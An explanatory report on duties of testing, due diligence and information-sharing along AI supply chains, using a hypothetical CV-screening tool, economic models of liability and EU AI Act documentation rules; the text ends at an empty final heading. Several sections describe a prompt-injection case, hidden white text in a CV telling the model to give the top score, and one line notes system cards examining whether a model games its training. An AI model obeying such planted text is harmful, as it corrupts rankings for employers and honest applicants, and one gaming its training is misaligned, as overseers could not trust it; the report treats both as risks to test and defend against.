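# Due diligence, testing and information-sharing duties along the AI supply chain

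## How AI products are assembled from several companies' work

An AI supply chain consists of the companies and people who supply the data, models, tools, hosting and software for an AI system, together with those who use the system. Few companies build a whole AI product themselves. Most firms cannot afford the data, specialist staff and computing power needed to train a large model, so they rent access to one that another company trained and write their own software around it. The rented model is usually general-purpose, meaning it can do many tasks and go into many products. Large language models, which power chatbots, are the best-known kind. The firm's software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, while the model stays on someone else's computers.

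Building AI products from several companies' work makes AI cheap to adopt, but it also means that the company whose name is on a product often did not make the part that fails. Regulators who want these products to be safe have to decide which company must test, which must check its suppliers, and which must tell the others what it knows.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts participants in the AI supply chain by what they contribute. Some supply infrastructure, such as chips and cloud computing. Others supply data, models, or in-between services such as monitoring. Then come the firms that sell finished products, and the people and organisations that use them. One company can have several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, rents out cloud computing and also sells office software with AI in it. "Upstream" means towards the suppliers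 of components, and "downstream" means towards the users of the finished system.

### A CV-screening tool and the four companies behind it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. When an applicant uploads a CV to an employer's website, the tool adds the job description and the software firm's standing instructions (a "system prompt") and sends all of it to a cloud host. The host runs a general-purpose model on its own machines and returns a score with a short explanation. The tool sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter reads the top twenty.

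Four companies took part in that ranking. The model developer trained the model and supplies it to others. The cloud host runs it and sells access. The software firm is the system developer, because it built a product for a particular use on top of the model. The employer is the deployer: it uses the system in its own work. (EU law has its own legal roles for these companies, which do not match these four exactly.)

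| Company | Knows | Controls | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data, its own test results, weaknesses it has found | How the model behaves, when a new version replaces an old one | The tool's instructions, the CVs, whom the employer hires |
| Cloud host | Which customers call which model, and when the service goes down | Access, hosting, the settings under which the model runs | How the developer trained the model, what a score leads to |
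| Software firm | Its instructions, its code, its own tests | The choice of model, how scores become a ranking | The training data, most of the reasons behind a change in the model |
| Employer | The job, the applicants, how the people it hired turned out | Whether to use the tool, how far recruiters rely on it | The instructions, the model, possibly even the model's name |

Contracts can shift these boundaries, and sometimes the host and the model developer are one company. The table describes a common starting position, but it probably makes the four companies look better informed than they are. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), downstream operators may add further processing after the developer and the deployer have done theirs and before the user gets the system. Each organisation in the chain can also add its own system prompts, and *Position is Power* (2025),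 a study of bias from such prompts, notes that each sees only the ones it wrote. Suppose the host adds an instruction to keep answers short, while the software firm's prompt requires a full explanation of every score. Recruiters then get shortened explanations, and nobody at either company can see both prompts.

### Functioning, resilience and security

Three words recur in proposals about what companies should test and disclose, and each covers a different way the CV tool can go wrong. The failures here are hypothetical.

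*Functioning* is how well a system does its intended task under the conditions in which people use it. The software firm tested its tool on CVs from office workers. The employer recruits nurses, many of whom qualified abroad, and the model misreads the names of foreign nursing diplomas and scores those applicants too low. The tool works the same way it did in the firm's tests, but the applicants are different, and the employer is the company best placed to notice the problem.

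*Resilience* is how well a system keeps working when its inputs, components or surroundings change or fail. The EU's AI Act uses the term "robustness". Suppose a software firm's tool ranks applicants using another company's model, and one night the model developer replaces that model with a newer version. The old version returned a score as "8", but the new one returns "8 out of 10". The tool's code accepts only a bare number, so it records a zero, and strong applicants drop to the bottom of the list. The model developer thought the change was harmless, and the software firm learns of it from a complaint.

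*Security* is how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to alter, misuse or steal it. For example, a job applicant could type a line in white on a CV's white background, telling the model to award the highest score. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it. How likely this is to work depends on how the developer trained the model and how the software firm separates its own instructions from the applicant's text, so neither company can control the risk alone.

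### Testing, checking suppliers and passing information on

A regulator could respond to the hidden-text trick with three different duties.

A duty to test would require the software firm to plant such lines in a few hundred sample CVs and count how many scores change. A duty of due diligence would require it to ask what the model developer has done about attacks of this kind and examine the evidence, both before and while it relies on the model. A duty to share information would require it to tell the employer how often the attack still works, so that recruiters can look out for it.

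A company can carry out due diligence, testing or information-sharing and neglect the other two. It may test thoroughly and tell no one the results, or collect a supplier's answers to a questionnaire without anyone testing them. The duties also have different requirements: testing requires access to a working system, due diligence requires a supplier who will answer questions, and information-sharing requires knowing who depends on the company.

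In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation with five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. Under the principle of safety, security and robustness, the government wrote that regulators may require the relevant actors in the AI life cycle to "regularly test or carry out due diligence" on a system's functioning, resilience and security. The life cycle here runs from a system's first design to its retirement.

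The sentence creates little firm obligation, because regulators only "may" require these things and the text does not define the three qualities separately. On a literal reading, the "or" allows an employer that cannot test a model to question its supplier instead, which is sensible. But it also allows the software firm to test its own product and never ask about the underlying model. It is also unclear which company has to act. The government's definition of an "AI supplier" does not resolve this, because it includes anyone with a role in researching, developing, training, implementing, deploying, maintaining, providing or selling AI systems. That covers the model developer, the host, the software firm and arguably the employer.

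The white paper covers information under a separate principle, on transparency. In an annex, the government expects regulators to ask for information about an AI system's nature and purpose, its data (including training data), its logic, and who is accountable for it. The government intended this information mainly for regulators, users and the people a system affects. It did not single out what a supplier owes to the next company in the chain.

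The UK government said that legal responsibility should go to those "best able to identify, assess and mitigate AI risks effectively". It warned that placing too much liability on businesses that merely use AI could discourage adoption, and that making developers of general-purpose models too liable for the many ways others might use them would hamper innovation. It judged that it was too soon to decide and left the existing allocation unchanged. For the fictional "Good AI Recruitment Limited", whose software shortlists candidates much as the CV tool does, it suggested that regulators could issue joint guidance identifying suitable supply-chain processes "such as due diligence or AI impact assessments". In guidance of February 2024, it told regulators that the principles were voluntary and that using them was at their discretion. What the regulators then did varied by sector.

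### The accountability horizon

The test of who is "best able" to manage a risk works only if somebody is able to manage it, which *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives reasons to doubt. Its central idea is the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". A company will generally know whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with, but it may have no means of finding out who is beyond them. Where the horizon falls depends on the company and the chain.

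In the CV example, the employer deals with the software firm, which deals with the host, which deals with the model developer. The developer is therefore three steps from the employer that rejects applicants, and probably neither can see what the other does.

Cobbe and colleagues point out that companies have incomplete information even about the suppliers and customers they can identify. A model's developer may not know the settings in which customers use it. Companies that deploy the model usually lack access to the model itself, and often to facts about how the developer specified, trained and tested it. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on risk assessment, which requires both kinds of knowledge. To judge whether the CV tool treats foreign-trained nurses fairly, someone has to know what the model learned about nursing diplomas and which nurses are applying. Cobbe and colleagues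 argue that in many cases no company knows or controls enough of both, and they call risk management arguably unsuitable for governing these chains.

Testing each component well does not show how the whole product will behave. Statistical guarantees that hold for one component may not hold once a developer combines it with others, and different companies may have evaluated their components against different threats. The supply chain also changes as developers update models, software firms add features that call on new services, and hosts change their terms, so a customer's understanding of it can become outdated within months.

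This argument comes from conceptual work by scholars of law and computer science, which gives examples but does not survey what companies actually know. It makes a strong case about what a company can see by default, but a weaker one about what a company could ever see, because some of the limits come from choices that people could make differently. The software firm, for example, could print the model's name and version in its manual. Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to help companies see further, including tracking data as it flows between companies and "know your customer" checks like those banks make, in which a model's supplier would ask what its customers intend to do. They expect modest gains. A supplier that monitors how customers use its service, for instance, still learns about only one or two steps of the chain.

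### The measured shape of today's supply chain

Even if no company can see the whole supply chain, outsiders can try to map it from public records. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues in November 2026, is the largest attempt so far. The researchers began with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, deals, investments and similar ties, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to process more than 13,000 of the resulting documents, twice each, and extract every relationship between two parties, including its type and direction. After they merged duplicate names and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the network contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

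To check the extraction, the researchers drew 50 relationships at random to compare with the source documents. Forty-five were right on every point checked, one had the wrong status, and they could no longer check the sources for the other four. This suggests that the relationships in the dataset are mostly accurate, but the check did not cover relationships that the search missed.

One recorded chain closely resembles the CV example: ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's language models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Counting only ties in which one organisation supplies another, Google has the most (426), followed by Microsoft (331), OpenAI (311), the chip designer NVIDIA (275) and Anthropic (236). Many more organisations depend on a supplier indirectly. Amazon has 198 such ties, but 1,018 organisations are within two steps downstream of it, and the totals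 for Google and NVIDIA are almost identical. Cobbe and colleagues think a company can see no further than about two steps along the chain.

Cen and colleagues also measured how unevenly companies share out the ties. A company's share *s* is its fraction of all the ties in the network. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

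The index would be 1 if one company had every tie, and 1/*n* if *n* companies had equal shares. Its reciprocal, 1/HHI, is therefore the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same index.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Supply ties only | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
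| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

The models part of the network has 1,204 companies but is as concentrated as it would be with about 28 equal ones. Hardware is more concentrated, and data is the least concentrated by the top-10% measure.

These shares count publicly documented ties, not revenue, and the researchers think revenue shares would probably show more concentration. However, their search method exaggerates the concentration of ties. All fifteen of the organisations with the most supply ties are among the 36 names the search started from, and a company that researchers search for every month will collect more ties than one they find by accident. Some of the concentration therefore comes from where they looked, though it would be surprising if all of it did.

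Cen and colleagues base their claim that concentration is rising on three measures that have trended upward: the top 10%'s share, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1), and the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (1/HHI). But a rising 1/HHI means *less* concentration. All three can rise together when many small companies join a network, because the newcomers widen the gap between large and small companies while diluting the share of the very largest. The figures support the view that the network is growing and very unequal, but they don't show whether the largest companies' hold on it is tightening.

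The map's lopsided shape matters for these duties. If a few dozen model developers and hosts supply much of the market, a rule requiring them to disclose more would reach many downstream firms at once. But those companies would be the least able to know what all those firms do with a model. The map is also least complete downstream. About 80% of the ties rest on a single document, the searches were in English, and private contracts are missing. A small firm that sold a CV-screening tool and appeared in only one press release would have fallen below the three-mention cut-off, and the employers who bought the tool would probably not have appeared either.

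## Why companies hold information back, and who can prevent a failure most cheaply

The companies behind a CV-screening tool each have information the others want, but they may not share it. The model developer, for example, may have test results showing that the model obeys instructions hidden in white text, and the software firm would gladly pay for them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the company that ends up using the system.

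### Risks that suppliers hide, miss or create together

Some suppliers know about a risk and don't disclose it. The paper suggests commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason, but cites no survey of suppliers. The explanation is plausible, because a list of a model's weaknesses is useful to rivals and attackers and may later come up in a lawsuit.

Other suppliers do not know that they have created a risk. For example, a model developer that never tested its model on foreign nursing diplomas has no information to withhold about how the model handles them. The paper cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works.

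Other risks arise only when companies combine their work. If a new model version returns "8 out of 10" and the ranking tool accepts only a bare number, strong applicants drop to the bottom of the list. The model developer probably wouldn't find this by testing the model, nor would the software firm by testing its tool with the old version.

A duty to disclose helps only when suppliers are hiding something they know. A supplier that has never looked for problems would have none to report, so the regulator would have to require testing as well. For risks that come from combining components, somebody has to test the assembled product, and its users need a way to report problems back to suppliers. The paper proposes keeping the main responsibility on the regulated user, such as a bank, and giving other companies duties according to what they contribute, know, control and could prevent. Cen and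 colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus showing that existing responsible-AI guidelines tend to assume centralised control, which does not fit how engineers work in these chains.

### When good suppliers disclose unprompted

According to a well-known argument in economics, regulators need not force sellers to disclose information, because sellers with good products will disclose it anyway and buyers will infer that the rest have worse products. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

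Suppose four model developers have measured how often hidden text changes a CV's score, and their rates are 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 16.5%, so the developers with 1% and 5% gain by publishing. Once they have, buyers expect 30% from the two silent ones, so the developer with 20% publishes too. Only the developer with 40% stays silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

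Unravelling works only if buyers know that the seller ran the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a silent firm may not have tested at all. If half of all developers had never tested for hidden text, and their models were no better or worse than the rest, buyers would expect about 21% from a silent developer. The developer with 40% could then stay silent and be taken for one that never tested.

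Sellers must also be able to prove what they say. Polinsky and Shavell assume they can, for instance by having a reputable independent body vouch for the results. This is harder for an AI component than for a finished product, because a test result for the model alone may mean little once a software firm has added its own instructions.

Buyers also have to care whether a tool is safe. An employer loses little when a tool wrongly rejects a nurse, while the nurse, who was never the tool's customer, loses a job. Buyers may therefore understand the test results and still not pay more for the safer tool. This is probably the most serious gap in the argument where AI systems make decisions about people.

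So should the law make disclosure compulsory? Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, returned to the subject and asked, among other things, whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing is expensive. Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose can make the problem worse. In their model a firm can pay to learn *h*, the harm its product will cause on average. Let π(*h*) be its profit when customers know *h*. If the firm must publish whatever it finds, the test is worth

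E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to it: the average profit over all possible results, minus the profit when customers assume average harm. If the firm may bury a bad result, the test is worth more, so more firms run it. Compulsory disclosure therefore gets more out of the tests that firms run, but they run fewer of them. Either rule can leave society better off.

The trade-off disappears if the regulator can also require the testing, which is a good reason to impose the two duties together. But regulators can only require the tests they think of. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

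They also find that the choice between the two disclosure rules does not matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Customers who know they will get full compensation have no need to study the risk, which firms build into their prices.

### Effort that the other companies cannot see

Much of the work that makes a system safe is invisible from outside. The software firm cannot tell whether the model developer spent a month or an afternoon looking for weaknesses. Both earn money if the tool works well, and each can blame the other if it fails.

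Holmstrom (1982) analysed this kind of situation in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. In the model, as described in Border's lecture notes of the same title, several people work on a joint project and only the total output *x* is visible, so any payment has to depend on *x* alone. The payments must also add up to *x*, a condition known as budget balance.

Call member *i*'s effort *aᵢ* and its cost *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*). The team as a whole does best when each member works until a little more effort costs as much as it adds:

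∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*)

But a member who receives a fixed share *sᵢ* of the output stops earlier, where

*sᵢ* · ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*)

The two conditions agree only if *sᵢ* = 1. Two companies cannot both receive all of the output, so at least one of them does too little. With equal shares, each ignores half the benefit of its work.

Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider, so that the companies' combined payments no longer have to equal the loss. For AI systems, the outsider could be a regulator that fines both companies the full cost of a failure. Each would then behave as if the whole loss were its own. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that the remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk. A small software firm would dislike the risk of a fine that could close it, and it might leave the market rather than test more.

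Free riding also occurs among companies at the same point in the chain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when one deployer checks an AI system, it pays the full cost, while others benefit from the resulting tools and safety knowledge. If deployers bear only a fraction of the harm their systems cause, they check too little, and as that fraction approaches zero, they stop checking altogether.

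### The least-cost avoider

Lawyers and economists have long used the rule of thumb that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should pay for it. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In a survey of liability rules, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) summarise his aim, apart from justice, as minimising the total cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and the legal system. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned the idea into a test. Instead of judging for itself which precautions were worthwhile, the court asks which party was better placed to make that judgment and act on it, and makes that party pay.

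A hypothetical example shows the rule's strengths and limits. Suppose 100 system developers build products on the same model, and each has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost £1,000,000. The model developer can cut that chance by 6 percentage points for all of them with one-off work costing £200,000, which is £2,000 per system developer. A system developer can cut it by 3 percentage points in its own product for £15,000. The figures below are per system developer.

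| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | 10% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| System developer only | £15,000 | 7% | £70,000 | £85,000 |
| Model developer only | £2,000 | 4% | £40,000 | £42,000 |
| Both | £17,000 | 1% | £10,000 | £27,000 |

The model developer is clearly the least-cost avoider. If the law makes it pay for every failure, it will spend £2,000 on precautions to save £60,000, but the system developer will do nothing, and the total cost will be £42,000. If the law instead puts all the liability on the system developer, that company will spend £15,000 to save £30,000, but the model developer will do nothing, and the total will be £85,000. Neither rule achieves the £27,000 total that would result if both companies took precautions, because each rule leaves one company with no reason to take a worthwhile precaution.

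Sharing the liability works here. The system developer acts if it bears more than half of the loss, since half of £30,000 is £15,000. The model developer needs to bear only a thirtieth. So any split that gives the system developer between 50% and about 97% gets both companies to act. The system developer needs the larger share, even though it is worse at preventing failures, because its precaution is only just worth taking.

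This avoids Holmstrom's problem because each company faces a yes-or-no choice and one of the precautions is very cheap. If the system developer's work cost £29,500, it would still be worth doing, but the company would do it only if it bore more than 98% of the loss. The model developer would still need to bear 3%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split of the loss would lead both companies to act. The law would have to charge them more than the loss in total, or look directly at what each of them did.

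Under a negligence rule, a court looks at what each company did, and a company pays only if it took too little care. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe the test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident times the size of the loss, *PL*. If *P* is the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability, both companies in the example fail the test when they do nothing (£2,000 is less than £60,000, and £15,000 is less than £30,000). A court that knew these numbers could therefore get both companies to take precautions without dividing the loss between them.

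Schäfer and Schönenberger note that courts and authorities have great difficulty identifying the efficient level of care, and that strict liability leaves this task to the company, which usually knows its own activity better. This advantage is weaker in AI supply chains, because the company may not know the efficient level of care either.

Writers on AI have recently begun to ask which failures each company should pay for, instead of which one company should pay. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for their users, would make the agent's supplier responsible for actions outside its permissions and for missing logs. The platform where the agent operates would be responsible for weak basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. The paper's model suggests this division but does not show that it is the only right rule. *Data Governance for Generative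 and Agentic AI* (2026) generalizes the point of the worked example, arguing that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. The paper criticizes current law because it often holds liable the human who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

### When private contracts can repair a bad rule

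It may matter little where the law puts liability, since companies can reallocate it by contract. People usually credit this view to the economist Ronald Coase. If the parties can bargain freely, without cost and with full information, they should reach the cheapest arrangement no matter who is liable at the start.

Under the worst rule in the example, the system developers bear all the liability. Each would gain £60,000 from the model developer's work, so four of them could split the £200,000 cost and still benefit. But each would prefer to let the other 99 pay, because everyone gets the improved model. The model developer can avoid this problem by charging every customer £2,000 more for a safer model, as long as customers can tell that it really is safer. If they can't, a developer that had done none of this work could charge the same, and sensible customers would refuse to pay the extra.

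If the liability starts with the model developer, the developer has to get 100 other companies to do £15,000 of work each. It could offer them a discount for doing the work and inspect the results, which is expensive. Or it could write into the contract that a system developer must repay, say, 60% of any loss, and let each firm decide whether to do the work. But a firm with only £300,000 cannot repay £600,000. The precaution saves it at most 3% of £300,000, or £9,000, so it does not spend the £15,000.

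*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) reaches a similar conclusion for agents who work on a project one after another. Because each agent can lose only a limited amount, Coase's result does not apply, and how the agents divide the gains affects how well they work.

Contracts between companies are least effective at preventing harm when the companies are not liable for it. If a rejected applicant has no claim against anyone, the software firm and the model developer have no liability to divide between them, and the applicant takes no part in their negotiations. Risks that nobody has noticed are also hard to price. Trade secrets and unequal bargaining power add to these difficulties. Some legal systems partly avoid them by making several companies jointly liable to the injured person.

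### A model in which a weak safety rule makes products less safe

Liability comes after a failure, but a regulator can also set a minimum level of safety in advance. It then has to decide which company must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a five-step game between a model developer and a system developer to study this decision.

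1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue. The model developer gets a share δ.
3. The model developer builds a model with safety β₀, at a cost of *c*₀β₀².
4. The system developer raises safety to β₁, at a cost of *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns *r*β₁, which the companies split as agreed. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

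The model developer's profit is therefore δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀², and the system developer's is (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)². The system developer moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Without regulation, it adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁ to whatever safety it receives. The model developer can predict this and chooses a safety level of δ*r*/2*c*₀. If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.50.

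Now the regulator requires the system developer to reach 0.49, a lower safety level than the product already had. The model developer can then do nothing, knowing that the system developer must reach 0.49 by itself or give up the business. The system developer stays because it still makes a tiny profit after doing all the work. The model developer earns more than before, and the product is slightly less safe. The table gives this case and three others, calculated from the paper's formulas with the equal split held fixed.

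| Rule | Model developer's safety work | System developer's safety work | Final safety | Model developer's profit | System developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| System developer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| System developer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Model developer must reach 0.5, system developer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

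In the full game, the companies renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues work through the 0.49 case, assuming the companies choose the split with the highest joint profit. The model developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, the system developer makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49.

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small. With the equal split, however, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so the loss can approach a quarter. The researchers prove that, for every split that gives both companies something, some minimum below the unregulated level reduces safety when imposed on the system developer alone. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found that minimums just below the unregulated level can reduce safety there too.

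The last row of the table shows the paper's more hopeful result. With suitable minimums on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Promising each other to work harder would not have achieved this, because the system developer moves last and would have gained by breaking its promise. Regulation makes such a promise credible, which might explain why some companies ask for it, though there are less flattering explanations too.

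The backfiring result depends on a few assumptions. Revenue has to rise with safety. If customers paid nothing extra for it, unregulated safety in this game would be zero and no minimum could lower it. The system developer also has to be able to make up for whatever the model developer leaves out. A software firm can filter hidden text out of CVs, for example, but a firm that rents a model cannot retrain it on nursing diplomas. If the system developer could not fill the gap, a model developer that did nothing would lose its customer. Finally, the model developer's share of the revenue must not shrink when it does less, which is why the companies in the game agree on the split before either starts work.

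In this game, both companies also know exactly how safe the model is, and breaking the rule is never worthwhile. There are no hidden weaknesses, so a duty to disclose would have no purpose. The game is therefore evidence about where to put safety standards, and only indirectly about who should share information.

### A reply from October 2026

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) changes several of these assumptions, and a minimum safety requirement no longer backfires. In this version, one model developer sells access to several competing system developers. The model developer first invests in safety training. Each system developer then negotiates its access fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to produce. A minimum at or below the safety level that system developers would reach anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces the model developer's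 investment.

Part of the reason is that the companies settle the fee after the model developer has done its safety work, so a worse model earns a lower fee. The cost assumptions also differ. In Tsoy's model, each additional piece of safety data costs the same, so a customer that receives a worse model brings it up to the same final level, and a weak minimum never binds. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, each further improvement costs more than the last, so a customer that receives a worse model ends at a lower level. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer may well differ between kinds of failure.

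The model developer may still do too little safety work, because it pays for all of that work but collects only part of what each customer gains from it. Let φ be the developer's bargaining power and ρ a measure of how well its safety data carries over to customers' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If the developer charges by subscription and customers also do some safety work, it gathers only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit. When φ and ρ are both one half, that is a quarter. Customers would together be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates separately.

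Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes perfect enforcement, and treats the system developers as alike. Very strict rules can cut profits so far that customers stop using the AI model or its developer leaves the market.

In an extension of the model, if the law moves part of an existing liability from the system developers to the model developer, safety investment and profits stay the same and only the access fee rises. This differs from the worked example, where the division of liability decided who acted, because the extension assumes that the model developer and each customer can agree on the customer's safety work as well as the fee, and can hold each other to that work. If the model developer cannot tell whether a customer did its £15,000 of work, it cannot offer such a contract, and the legal division matters again.

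## What a model developer tells the companies that build on its model

A software firm that builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model knows that model mostly from documents. It can run its own tests, but it needs some idea of what to test for. The developer may have published a model card or a system card, and EU law now usually entitles the firm to documentation written for companies that build on the model.

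### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model and describes how the developer trained and tested it, what people should use it for and where it performs badly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when most models did a single job. They wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide bad results for one group.

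*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the model card format to nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic parts. The comparison doesn't fit a general-purpose model very well. A capacitor does the same few things in every circuit, so its datasheet can cover nearly everything a buyer needs to know. But a developer whose customers include recruiters, law firms and game studios can't report how well its model does each of their jobs.

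A system card describes a model and the safeguards its developer puts around it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documents for five leading models of late 2025 and found large differences in what they covered. OpenAI wrote most about safety testing for GPT-5, including attacks by outside testers and the risk that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 covered how the model behaves as an agent, whether it games its training, and its welfare. xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack for Grok 4.1, while Meta gave more space to Llama 4's environmental footprint.

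Some of this is useful to the maker of the CV tool. For example, results on resistance to attack can help the maker judge whether an applicant could raise a score by hiding white text in a CV. But a test of whether the model helps with weapons doesn't show whether it scores foreign-trained nurses fairly. The developers understandably wrote mainly about dangers that are present however the model is used, because they don't know what it will be used for.

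According to Mamirov and colleagues, developers also rarely revise their documents after a major update, so the firm may be reading about a version it no longer uses.

### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model (the "provider" in the Act) to inform companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems, regardless of what the developer chooses to publish. Under paragraph 1(b) of *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the information must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

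*Annex XII* to the Act contains the minimum list. The developer must describe:

- the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
- its release date, distribution, licence, architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model)
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and how the model works with other hardware and software
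- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer cleaned and selected it.

This list does not include test results. Paragraph 1(a) of the same article requires the file that the developer keeps for regulators to include "the results of its evaluation", but the law does not expressly require the developer to show those results to customers. The general standard in paragraph 1(b) probably requires more than the annex does, because it is hard to see how anyone could get a good understanding of a model's limitations without a single test result. However, a developer that wants to do as little as possible will follow only the annex.

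The duty does not override trade secrets or intellectual property. It also does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose developers publish the weights (the model's parameters) and information about architecture and usage, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. A firm that builds on such an exempt model may receive no documentation, but it can run and inspect the model on its own computers.

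### The Model Documentation Form

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 53, and those that don't must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The code includes a *Model Documentation Form* with boxes showing who may see each item. Model developers should give system developers the items marked for them without being asked. The EU's AI Office can request the items marked for it, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. The Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request.

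| Field | System developers | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the developer, model and public versions | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | No | Yes |
| Release dates | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models it derives from | Yes | Yes |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Key design specifications, with reasons | No | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
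| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | AI Office only |
| Number of parameters | A range | AI Office: precise; national: a range |
| Distribution channels | Those open to them | All, with links and level of access |
| Licence | Type of licence | Link or copy |
| Extra assets, such as evaluation code | Yes, if any | AI Office only |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses, or restricted ones | Yes | Yes |
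| Kinds of system it suits, or does not suit | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | Yes | No |
| Steps in training, and reasons for the main choices | No | Yes |
| Types of data, and broad categories of origin | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
| Amount of data | No | Yes |
| Subjects, places and languages in the data | No | Yes |
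| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against unsuitable data sources | No | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Training time, computation and energy | No | Yes |
| Computation needed to run the model | No | Yes |

The form recommends a length for most written answers, such as 20 words for the architecture and 200 for the intended uses. A developer that followed these recommendations would give its customers about 1,100 words of description, plus names, dates and ticked boxes. That is enough for a customer to connect the model to a product and find out what the licence forbids.

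Customers can also request information beyond what the form contains. The code's Transparency Chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires signatories to publish contact details for such requests. Signatories must also provide any further information a system developer needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. These requests could matter more than the form, especially for a firm that rents its model through a cloud host and has never dealt with the developer. But the firm has to know what to ask for, and the developer can still object that the answer is a trade secret.

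Signatories must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after release. The form has no box for the employer that uses the CV tool, because the only companies it covers are those that build AI systems.

### What the maker of the CV tool needs

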